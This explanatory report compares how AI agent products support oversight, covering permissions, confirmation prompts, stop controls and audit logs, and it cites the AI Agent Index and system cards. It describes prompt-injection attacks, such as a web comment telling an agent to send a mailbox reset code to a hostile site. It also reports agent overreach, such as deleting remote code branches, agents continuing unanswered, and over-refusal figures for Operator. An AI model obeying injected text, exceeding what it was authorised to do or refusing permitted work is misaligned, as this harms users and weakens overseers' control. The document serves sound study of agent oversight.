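# How AI agent products let users oversee, limit and account for what agents do

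## What AI agents do and where a user can control them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy and leave a person to act on it, but an agent with access to the shop's payment service can issue the refund. Companies now sell agents that send email, buy goods, edit files and update customer records. Users need ways to limit what an agent may do, stop it, and find out afterwards what it did. Products differ a good deal in how they provide these, partly because their makers disagree about how much checking they can reasonably ask users to do.

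### The agent loop

Most agents run the same basic cycle. *Agent loop*, a technical guide from Anthropic, describes this cycle for Claude Code, the company's agent that people operate mainly by typing requests in a terminal. The model receives the user's request, general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It then replies in text or makes a tool call, which is a request to a program or service, such as to send an email or run a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model uses it to decide what to do next. The cycle ends when the model replies without making a tool call.

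The guide's example is a request to fix failing software tests. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn is only a short report to the user. Nobody types anything between the request and the report, and a larger job can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way.

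The model only requests an action, and the surrounding software executes it. The software can therefore check a request against rules, hold it until a person answers, or refuse it. The task can continue after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Developers can also cap a run's turns or spending, though a run can slightly exceed its budget because the software adds up the cost only after each response arrives.

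*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) models the loop as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, its current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is partial, and a window can change or a permission request can appear after the agent has formed its plan. The agent can also lose constraints during long tasks. When a task fills the context window, the text a model can work with at one time, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A user who types "never email a customer without asking me" at the start of a long session therefore has weaker protection than one who sets the same limit in the permission settings, which the software applies to every call.

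### Three kinds of product, five levels of autonomy

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent products by how people mainly operate them. A chat agent, such as ChatGPT, works mainly through conversation. Claude Code is also in this group because it can do general work through typed commands. A browser agent, such as Perplexity's Comet, works mainly by operating web pages or a computer's screen. An enterprise agent platform, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, lets an organisation build, deploy and manage its own agents. That organisation, rather than the company that made the product, is then the deployer, the party that puts an agent to use.

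Products of the same kind can differ in how much they require of the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and divides it into five levels according to the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for their own use, adopts these five levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work.

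| Level and user's role | How the work divides | Control the user must have | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User plans and decides; agent helps on request | Agent acts only when invoked or after approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; user can edit the agent's work | Takeover and handback; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent |
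| 3. Consultant | Agent plans and does most tasks; user supplies preferences and expertise | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| 4. Approver | Agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Devin, a software engineering agent |
| 5. Observer | Agent plans and does everything | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a system for automated research |

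The border between levels 3 and 4 is the least obvious. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what the report most needs to contain. At level 4, it has already picked a format, a casual document in bullet points, and asks only for a yes or no. This saves the user effort on minor choices but makes it easier to approve without thinking, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem for level 4.

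A higher level does not always mean more danger. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator may do less harm than one that constantly checks with its user but has access to many tools. Neighbouring levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues note that this is the case when a level 4 agent needs only one quick approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone. A single product can span several levels, too. Staufer and colleagues placed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, depending on the task.

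### The points of control

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they oversaw agents at four points: when setting limits beforehand, when planning with the agent, while it worked (rarely), and when reviewing the result. The order partly reflects the interview questions, which covered work before, during and after a task. It still matches the controls that products offer, except that products also let users decide about a single action.

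Before an agent starts work, a user can set permissions, which are standing rules that allow a type of action, block it or require the agent to ask first. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for the outside services that a user connects to ChatGPT. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before even reading information. Under the next, it can read without asking but must ask before making any change. The third also allows low-risk actions without asking, and the loosest allows every supported action. A setting can apply to one account only, so a work mailbox can have tighter rules than a private one. Employers can add restrictions that an employee's saved approval does not override. A sandbox also limits an agent, by isolating it in an environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts it can reach.

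Some products then ask for plan approval, where the user accepts or changes the whole plan before work starts. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores a project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Other products skip this step. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that starts immediately and shows a live checklist, so the user can follow its work and redirect it.

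A confirmation prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it happens. ChatGPT displays a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow similar actions from then on, which creates a standing rule. Repeated prompts can cause approval fatigue, in which the user pays less attention, so some makers use a second AI model, called a reviewing model, to allow or block the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this arrangement as the default for individual and team subscribers from August 2026.

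While the agent is running, the user can follow its trace, the step-by-step account of its actions, and intervene. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress, whereas a typed correction waits until the current calls finish. If the current call sends an email, only Escape might stop it. Browser tools may also let the user take over. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that ChatGPT Work has since replaced, describes how the agent paused at login pages so that the user could type the password, and took no screenshots during that time. The agent also had a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. However, the reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* sometimes could not take control when the agent requested it, in some cases because the screen had frozen.

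After the agent finishes, the user may still be able to view the trace. An audit log is a stored record of who or what took which action, kept for later investigation, perhaps by someone who was not there. Some products also let the user undo changes. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. This covers only files, and Anthropic states that it cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases.

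### How actions go wrong

An action is reversible if the user can restore the earlier state. A file edit is reversible as long as a copy of the original exists, but a sent email is irreversible once the recipient has read it. A refund falls in between, because the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get the money back. OpenAI's reasons for extra review include how hard an action is to undo, whether it affects other services and whether it exposes sensitive information.

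How an agent acts also affects what a user can later inspect or repair. Chen and colleagues point out that mouse clicks work on almost any screen, but a small error in position or timing can make the agent press the wrong button, and a single click may confirm a deletion. Direct calls to a service are often easier to log, though one call can do more damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes several causes of dangerous actions, with cases from the company's own incident log. One is overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete versions on a remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another cause is an honest mistake, where the agent gets a fact wrong, for example by treating a shared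 resource as a test copy. A model may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not then seeing this in practice.

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and has access to the user's email. An attacker's comment on a web page contains an instruction to find a password reset code in the mailbox and send it to a hostile site. The attack is possible because the model can receive the user's requests and a stranger's text in the same stream of information. Products respond partly with rules about whose instructions the agent should follow. Under OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a website's text cannot authorise a sensitive action, and the user must confirm just before the agent sends sensitive information,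 even after approving the site or the task.

### One refund in three products

Suppose a customer of an online shop ordered a kettle and received a toaster. An employee asks an agent to find the order, issue a refund and email the customer. Finding the order changes nothing, but the refund moves money and the email can't be recalled once sent. The agent could overreach by adding a voucher that nobody authorized. It could mistakenly refund another customer with the same surname. Or the complaint could contain an injected instruction to send the money to a different account.

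With a chat agent, the employee might connect the shop's order, payment and email services to ChatGPT and allow it only to read without approval. The agent then finds the order without asking, but asks before issuing the refund and again before sending the email. If the employee had allowed all actions, both could go ahead without a prompt. The conversation would hold the request and the agent's account of the outcome, but OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* cautions that neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT establishes that a provider completed a transaction. The employee should therefore check the payment service's own records. The employer might have even less evidence, since OpenAI's compliance logs for companies using the older ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the individual actions.

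A browser agent would work through the shop's order pages. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an extension that operates web pages in the user's browser. In its manual mode, the older version first presents a plan naming the websites it will use, while the newer one asks before each action. Either version could find the order, but the guide prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode, which on an ordinary reading includes refunds. The employee would have to issue the refund by hand, and the agent could then write and send the email. The guide also prohibits following instructions found in emails, so the agent could not act on the customer's complaint alone. Afterwards the employee can check a history of permissions, which does not record every click.

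OpenAI's cloud browser instead asks for separate confirmation of consequential actions, according to MacStories, so a refund might go through once the employee agrees. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* still recommends a connected app over the browser when an app supports the task.

On an enterprise agent platform, the employee may not be present when the agent runs. The company builds the agent once and sets it to start whenever a complaint arrives, so it makes the main decisions at the design stage: which records the agent may read, whether it may issue refunds, and who must approve them. HubSpot's Breeze, which Staufer and colleagues examined, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. The refund and the email could then go out before anyone at the shop had read the complaint. Enterprise platforms can keep fuller records, however. OpenAI's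 *Workspace agents security overview*, on agents that companies build within ChatGPT, describes unchangeable log files that cover triggers, runs and the use of connected services, with nearly all entries available within 30 minutes. Such a log could help a supervisor work out how a wrong refund happened, but probably not in time to stop it.

There are five main views about which controls to rely on most. The first is that users should approve each consequential action, and the second is that a reviewing model should make that decision. The third favours enforced limits, where software restricts an agent to what it has been allowed in advance to reach. The fourth favours central governance, where the organisation that deploys the agents manages their permissions and records. The fifth is that oversight should not rely on users at all, and that the companies that make and deploy agents should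 be responsible for it.

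## How chat agents, browser agents and enterprise platforms compare

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) is the most detailed comparison of agent products. It records 45 items of information about each of 30 products, as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat agents, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms. From 95 candidates, the researchers selected products that could make at least three tool calls on their own, change things outside the conversation and do general work without a software engineer to set them up. Each product also needed a large public following or a prominent maker. The index therefore leaves out specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents, and smaller companies may document their products differently.

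The Index covers what companies disclose, which does not always match what their products do. The researchers read manuals, watched demonstrations and opened accounts where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Companies had four weeks to correct the draft entries, but only 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The Index's count of stop buttons therefore includes only products whose makers document one, and some makers may describe theirs only to paying customers. For enterprise platforms, the researchers assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, but many customers probably use a less capable one.

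### Autonomy and control at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants in ordinary use at levels 1 to 3 of the five-level scale. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, so the user can redirect them at every turn. In the same product, a "deep research" mode, in which the agent works through many sources before reporting back, can reach levels 3 to 5. Claude Code ranged from level 1 to level 4, depending on whether the user asked it only for a plan or let it act without approval.

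Browser agents operated at levels 4 and 5. Users of Comet and Browser Use could not easily steer a task once it had started. The paper counts both among its five browser agents, but the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise platform, which would leave one in five. Percentages for such a small group are weak evidence.

Agents on enterprise platforms had a lower level of autonomy while being built than afterwards. The builder typically chooses triggers, actions and safeguards on a visual canvas with some help from AI, which corresponds to level 1 or 2. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then completes its task without human involvement.

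Whether agents asked for approval depended on how risky the action was. Three command-line agents asked before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products, including ChatGPT Agent and Opera's Neon browser, had a watch mode.

Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four others documented none, even though their agents could run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. On some enterprise platforms, users could only stop every agent or withdraw one from use altogether. A shop with a faulty refund agent might then also have to stop the agent that answers delivery questions.

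Ten products showed a detailed trace and the model's written reasoning. Six summarised the reasoning but gave no detailed account of tool calls. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many enterprise platforms, public documents did not make clear whether a customer could inspect an individual run.

Information about safety was the scarcest. The Index has eight safety entries per product, and 135 of the 240 were empty. The empty share was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Only four products had a system card, a developer's report on safety tests, that covered the agent as well as the model inside it. The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23, while nine makers published capability scores for their agents. Nine products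 had a documented sandbox or similar isolation, and nine had no documented safeguards of any kind. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight entries. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi each had information in only one.

These gaps do not establish that enterprise agents are the most dangerous. Makers of enterprise agents tend to publish certificates for data security and legal compliance instead. These may matter a great deal to a company's lawyers, but they do not show how often an agent would make a mistake such as refunding the wrong customer.

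The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind of product at the end of 2025, with individual products named where practice varied.

| | Chat agents | Browser agents | Enterprise platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default autonomy | Levels 1–3 in ordinary conversation; up to 4 in ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–2 while someone builds the agent; often 3–5 once it runs |
| Approval steps | The user directs each turn; agents run by typed commands ask before edits and commands | Mostly for logins and payments; none observed in Comet | The builder decides; Breeze asks by default |
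| Stop control | At any time in ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code | At any time in Comet, though with little chance to steer; none documented for MobileAgent | Varies; sometimes only by stopping all agents or withdrawing one from use |
| Record kept | The conversation, usually with a full or summarised trace | Comet lists each action in a sidebar | Often unclear for individual runs |
| Who sets the limits | The user, within limits set by the maker and any employer | The user and the maker; websites may also block agents | The organisation that deploys the agent, using the maker's options |

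### ChatGPT Agent: from answering questions to acting on the web

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It worked on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted, with its own browser and a terminal with limited network access. The Index places it at levels 2 to 4. The user could take over the browser and hand it back, which is typical of level 2. The agent could also ask for the user's views, as at level 3, but in some cases it went ahead if no answer came, which the Index puts at level 4. Some steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, required the user's input. The user could follow the agent's reasoning and actions, or switch to a simplified view of its screen, and could stop it at any time.

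Staufer and colleagues were mainly concerned that one interface covered everything from answering questions to taking actions on websites, so users might not anticipate which requests would have consequences outside the chat. "Which hotel is cheapest?" and "Get me the cheapest hotel" look similar, but an agent could take the second as an instruction to book. ChatGPT users at least had a signal at the time, because they had to pick agent mode from a menu or type a command to start it. OpenAI also advised against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

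Even with this product, the user was not always at the keyboard. Tasks usually took between five and 30 minutes, long enough for most people to turn to something else. After a task finished, the user could also schedule it to repeat daily, weekly or monthly.

Now that ChatGPT Work has replaced this agent, OpenAI directs users to a cloud browser that runs on its own computers for work on websites. According to *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), a guide from the security company Harmonic Security, OpenAI combined ordinary chat, Work and its coding agent Codex in a single desktop app on 9 July 2026. OpenAI says ChatGPT chooses when to use the browser, so users no longer have to select it. They therefore no longer take a deliberate step from asking to delegating, at least for tasks on the web.

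In ChatGPT, a permission prompt partly serves as a sign that a conversation has turned into a task. By default, the agent must ask the user before using a website, as MacStories reported. The user can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or allow all sites, which OpenAI discourages. Someone who relaxes this setting must still confirm consequential actions, but might get no earlier sign that a task has begun.

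Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI now offers within ChatGPT, are a larger change. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes an assistant that has its own computer and keeps working between conversations. The user chooses what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, a dot notices that a television the user recently bought now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot finds the task itself and involves the user only near the end, which is closer to level 4 than to the turn-by-turn conversation that Staufer and colleagues treated as typical of chat.

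The default for employers has also changed from opt-in to opt-out. ChatGPT Agent was off in Enterprise workspaces until the workspace owner enabled it. Since 18 November 2026, dots have been available in eligible Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opts out.

### Perplexity Comet: few chances to intervene

Comet, which Perplexity released in July 2025, is a web browser with a built-in agent. Staufer and colleagues gave it the highest autonomy rating in the AI Agent Index, levels 4 to 5, because it proceeded on its own after the first request. According to the Index's *Comet* entry, they could not decide between the two levels because they had never seen it ask for approval.

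Comet does show the user what the agent is doing, though. It tints the browser window while the agent is working and lists the actions and the model's reasoning in a sidebar. According to the entry, the user can also pause or stop the agent at any time, which qualifies the paper's statement that people could not easily intervene. The difficulty was correcting the agent partway through. If it put shoes of the wrong size in the basket, the user could stop it and start again, provided they noticed before it paid.

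Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of Perplexity's Comet agent, no outside testing and no sandbox. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but security researchers still found several weaknesses in 2025. Comet could treat malicious content on a web page as commands, and a specially written web address could extract data from services connected to the browser. Without an approval step, users may be protected from such an attack only if they spot it in the sidebar.

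It is unclear whether Comet now asks for approval. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, describes an update that requires the user's explicit permission before sensitive operations such as logging in or completing a purchase. *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards*, from The Technology Express, gives much the same account and adds that users can stop the assistant or give it more guidance while it works. The update appears to predate the Index's cut-off. If so, the Index's researchers either missed it or never triggered a permission request.

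Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, by contrast, states that the standard consumer version navigates, drafts emails and makes purchases without approval for each action. Users can restrict these abilities in the settings. The accounts might be compatible on low-risk steps, which the update leaves to the agent, but they conflict on purchases. Adversa sells security services, so it has some interest in finding faults. The two articles seem to repeat Perplexity's announcement without testing it. Anyone who wants to rely on the pause could test it on a cheap order first.

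Other browser agents had more approval steps than Comet, so working through web pages does not require Comet's design. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in OpenAI's own browser pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching. It cannot download files or install extensions, and people can run it without access to the accounts they are logged in to. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the agent needs approval for every action on some websites, but it also has a mode that skips all approvals. The amount of oversight therefore depends on the mode chosen as well as the maker's default.

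### HubSpot Breeze: approval at the design stage

HubSpot sells software for managing customers, sales and marketing. Companies that use it can build Breeze agents by filling in templates, without writing code. Staufer and colleagues rated building an agent at levels 1 to 3 and the finished agent at level 5 when an event starts it automatically. Companies also choose at the design stage whether to require approval, and agents can run in the background without it.

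HubSpot's *Use tools in Breeze studio*, updated in July 2026, sorts an agent's tools into those that get data, those that generate content and those that take action, such as updating a customer record or publishing a page. For a tool that takes action, the builder can turn off the default permission request with a switch labelled "Review before running this tool". Because each tool has its own switch, a company could require review before an agent publishes anything but let it update records without review. The person who makes that choice may not be the one who has to explain a wrong record to a customer.

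Since the Index's cut-off, HubSpot has developed approval controls for its agents and made it easier to start them automatically in the background. Its March 2026 release included approval controls for tools that work on customer records, according to Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026). Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reported in January that a feature for running agents from automated workflows was in private testing. HubSpot labelled the feature a beta in March but had removed the label by September. In a related product, HubSpot lets a message in an outside service such as Slack start a workflow.

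HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* explains how a company can choose what triggers an agent, what information it receives and what it returns. The instructions include no approval step and no way to stop a single run. The limit is 500 runs a day. Checking each one for a minute would take a person more than eight hours, so a company running the feature at that limit has a strong reason to turn review off.

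Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* also reports that Breeze has no control for stopping an individual background run. A company could presumably switch off the workflow to prevent new runs, but an agent already at work might still finish. Digital Applied reported that HubSpot's Customer Agent, which handles customers' enquiries, now displays an "audit card" listing the actions it took, such as changing a customer's details, which helps colleagues who look at the case later.

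The safety information for HubSpot's Breeze is typical of enterprise platforms. HubSpot uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools for language models, and hired a company to try to break into the system, but it published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues thought Breeze was partly protected by working mostly on a company's internal databases, which they called a natural sandbox. That seems right for an agent that only sorts sales contacts, but it is less convincing for one that can publish content, because a mistake can reach the public within seconds.

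### Why the kinds differ

Much of the difference comes from who owns the environment the agent works in. OpenAI owned the virtual computer that ChatGPT Agent used, so it could restrict the network connection and pause the agent when a login page appeared. HubSpot likewise runs the customer database that a Breeze agent edits. Because HubSpot knows which tools change records and which only read them, it can sort actions by type and attach an approval switch to each.

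A browser agent works on websites that belong to other people. Staufer and colleagues point out that these owners may have no relationship with the agent's maker and no way to agree terms with it. They may not know that an agent is visiting, since six of the 30 products presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The agent also has to work out from the page alone which button places an order. If it works in the user's own browser, it may also have access to the user's accounts. Adversa reports that nothing separates Comet's agent from the user's logins and open tabs.

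The website's owner also decides what there is to see and record. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent instructed to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page listed a nightly rate, marked as including a mandatory charge, but had no information about tax, so the agent could not tell whether the stay was within budget even after reading everything available. If it had booked and gone over budget, the only record of the terms shown at the time would have been its own. An approval step would not have helped much, because the user would have seen the same incomplete price.

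The products also differ in who configures the agent. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account sets the permissions, sees the prompts and bears most of the consequences, so they can tighten the settings after a bad result. In a company account these roles are more separate, since the employer's policy may govern the approval prompts, as OpenAI notes. They are even more separate on an enterprise platform, where one employee builds an agent for colleagues and customers who may never see its settings. In both Breeze and OpenAI's agents for companies, actions that change something need human approval by default, but the person who builds the agent can turn this requirement off.

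The platform's maker and the customer who builds an agent on it also know different things. Staufer and colleagues describe an enterprise agent as a joint product in which the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. For example, HubSpot cannot know that one shop's "VIP" label means "refund without question", and the shop cannot see why the model applied the label to the wrong person. Most products also involve a third party, the model's developer, because almost all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which the product's maker often did not develop.

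The last difference is whether a person is present when the agent runs, which probably affects approval most. Confirmation prompts, watch modes and stop buttons all need somebody at the screen. Chat agents could rely on them because a person is normally present in a conversation. Browser agents are in between because the user starts the task but may then open another tab. When an incoming email starts an enterprise agent, approval works only if the builder has routed approval requests to a colleague and accepted the delay.

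Whether someone is present while an agent works depends less on the kind of product than it did when the Index appeared. A dot is part of a chat product, but it can work while its owner is asleep. A Breeze agent with review switched on waits for a person, although it belongs to the group that the Index associates with unattended runs. A company comparing products therefore needs to ask who will be there when the agent acts, and what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. ChatGPT Agent sometimes carried on when nobody answered its questions, but most shops would presumably prefer an agent to wait for an answer before giving a refund.

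## The case for asking the user before each consequential action

Supporters of confirmation prompts think every agent should stop before it spends money, sends a message in the user's name or deletes something, and continue only if the user agrees. In their view, it can search, read and draft without interruption.

The user often knows things that are not in any setting or record. An employee who asks an agent to refund a customer for a toaster may remember that a colleague has already promised a replacement by phone. The agent cannot look that up, and nobody would think to write a rule about it. If the agent asks for approval just before issuing the refund, the employee can stop it.

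The user also has the authority to agree. The refund comes out of the shop's money, and the email goes out under the employee's name. A model might correctly predict that the employee would say yes, but the employee still hasn't consented. A general permission is not quite consent either, because someone who lets an agent send email has permitted thousands of possible messages and probably wants only a few of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent may technically do and what the user intended.

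A person can also stop an irreversible action that nobody thought to write a rule against. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that some risks remained unpredictable despite many safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. For example, an employee who sees that an agent is about to email all 4,000 customers instead of one can refuse, even if no rule forbids it.

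OpenAI researchers made a similar argument more than a year before the company released its first browser agent. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of a mistake. They also noted that a user who must approve many decisions has less time to think about each one.

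### How a product decides when to ask

Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, is a useful example because the company published much of its reasoning. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI first separated tasks, which are users' goals, from actions, the steps an agent takes towards them. For example, the task of buying a pair of shoes includes the actions of searching for shoes, going to the checkout and completing the purchase.

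OpenAI then graded tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others, and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. A poor search for shoes does no harm, but if the agent buys the wrong pair, the user loses money or at least has to return the shoes. Based on these grades, OpenAI required Operator to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse to buy or sell stocks.

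OpenAI then trained the model to recognise these cases. For a later version of Operator, it used additional safety data to teach the model when to confirm and when to refuse. During a task, the model had to identify that its next step belonged to a risky category, stop, and describe the step to the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all emails under a certain label in Gmail. Operator selects the emails, reports that it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. Although the user has already requested the deletion, the question gives them a chance to see which emails "all" includes.

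The weakness of this design is that it relies on the model's judgement about when to prompt the user. If the agent mistakes a button that places an order for one that leads to the next page, it can place the order without a prompt. This problem affects connected apps less, because software can check each tool call against the user's settings.

### How often the agents asked

OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from many emails, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

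OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In its test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a similar overall confirmation rate of 91.0% for Operator's successor, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI considered 91.0% an underestimate because of limitations in the test. ChatGPT Agent did much better on the most serious actions. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions, for example on a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. Both products have since been replaced, so these rates show what training achieved in 2025 but are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

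Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent prompts the user needlessly, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Nor does it measure whether the user notices the mistake. A prompt that names the recipient gives the user a good chance of catching a misdirected email, but the wrong date on a medication reminder is harder to spot, even if the prompt includes it. The 90% reduction in risk presumably depends on users catching most of the errors they see, and experiments described later test whether they do.

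Confirmations can also stop some prompt injections. Across 31 test scenarios, training reduced Operator's susceptibility rate from 62% to 23%. ChatGPT Agent resisted 95% of one set of attacks on its visual browser, but only 67% of those that required it to fetch sensitive information. These figures are for the model alone, without automated monitors or confirmations. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to email a password reset code to a stranger, a confirmation may still let the user see the email before it is sent. But a confirmation doesn't help if the agent leaks the code through a step that seems harmless, such as opening a web address that contains it. OpenAI's description of confirmations and similar measures as "speed bumps" for attackers seems about right.

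### Supervision, takeover and refusal

OpenAI supplemented confirmations with watch mode, which paused Operator on certain websites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT Agent turned this mode on when its visual browser entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task. If the agent fails to ask when it should, a user watching the screen may still see the error. But watch mode can detect only whether the user is present and active, so the agent may keep running while the user scrolls idly through the page.

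OpenAI says Operator used takeover, in which the user types information that the agent should not see, for payment details as well as passwords. Takeover protects this information but requires the user to be present at every login. Futurism quoted an early user who found Operator "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed some. The complaint suggests that an agent can ask too often at some points in a session and too rarely at others.

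OpenAI's newer products need takeover less often. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. For purchases, ChatGPT Wallet gives the agent a payment token instead of the card details, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). These tools keep passwords and card details from the model, as takeover did. But takeover also brought the user back to the screen before the agent entered an account, which a password manager may not do.

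Some tasks were off limits even with the user's approval. Operator declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application, refusing 94% of such tasks in a test. The later version of Operator refused 98% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, but ChatGPT Agent refused only 89%. When an agent fails to refuse such a task, a confirmation prompt might be the last safeguard before it acts.

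If agents should ask because users have authority over their own money, it is not obvious why OpenAI should have Operator refuse a transfer that the user would approve. The best answer is probably that one hurried click is too weak a safeguard when a mistake could empty an account. But caution can also lead to needless refusals. On one standard test of conversational requests, Operator avoided them only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

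### What current products ask about

Current products differ in which actions they ask the user to approve and how much each approval covers. The table draws on the makers' documents and the reporting described in earlier sections.

| Product | When it asks | What can go ahead without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Before reading, before any change or only before higher-risk actions, depending on the setting | Low-risk actions, or more on some accounts, if the user allows it |
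| ChatGPT's cloud browser | By default before using a website, and again before consequential actions | Visits to sites that ChatGPT approves, or to all sites, if the user allows it |
| Dots | Before each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet | Other actions that the user has allowed the dot to take alone |
| Claude in Chrome | In manual mode, before each action; an older version first asks about a plan | In the mode that skips approvals, everything except prohibited actions such as purchases |
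| Comet | Before logins and purchases, according to two reports of an update; Adversa AI disputes this for purchases | Low-risk steps |

For connected apps, OpenAI limits the broadest standing permission, "Always allow", to eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. Employees in managed workspaces cannot use it, and it does not cover actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action without showing a prompt. These limits make it harder for users to give up control of their most serious actions with one hasty click.

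Users can choose what a dot may do alone and set their preferences as "Custom Rules", according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI also adds a separate check before a dot acts.

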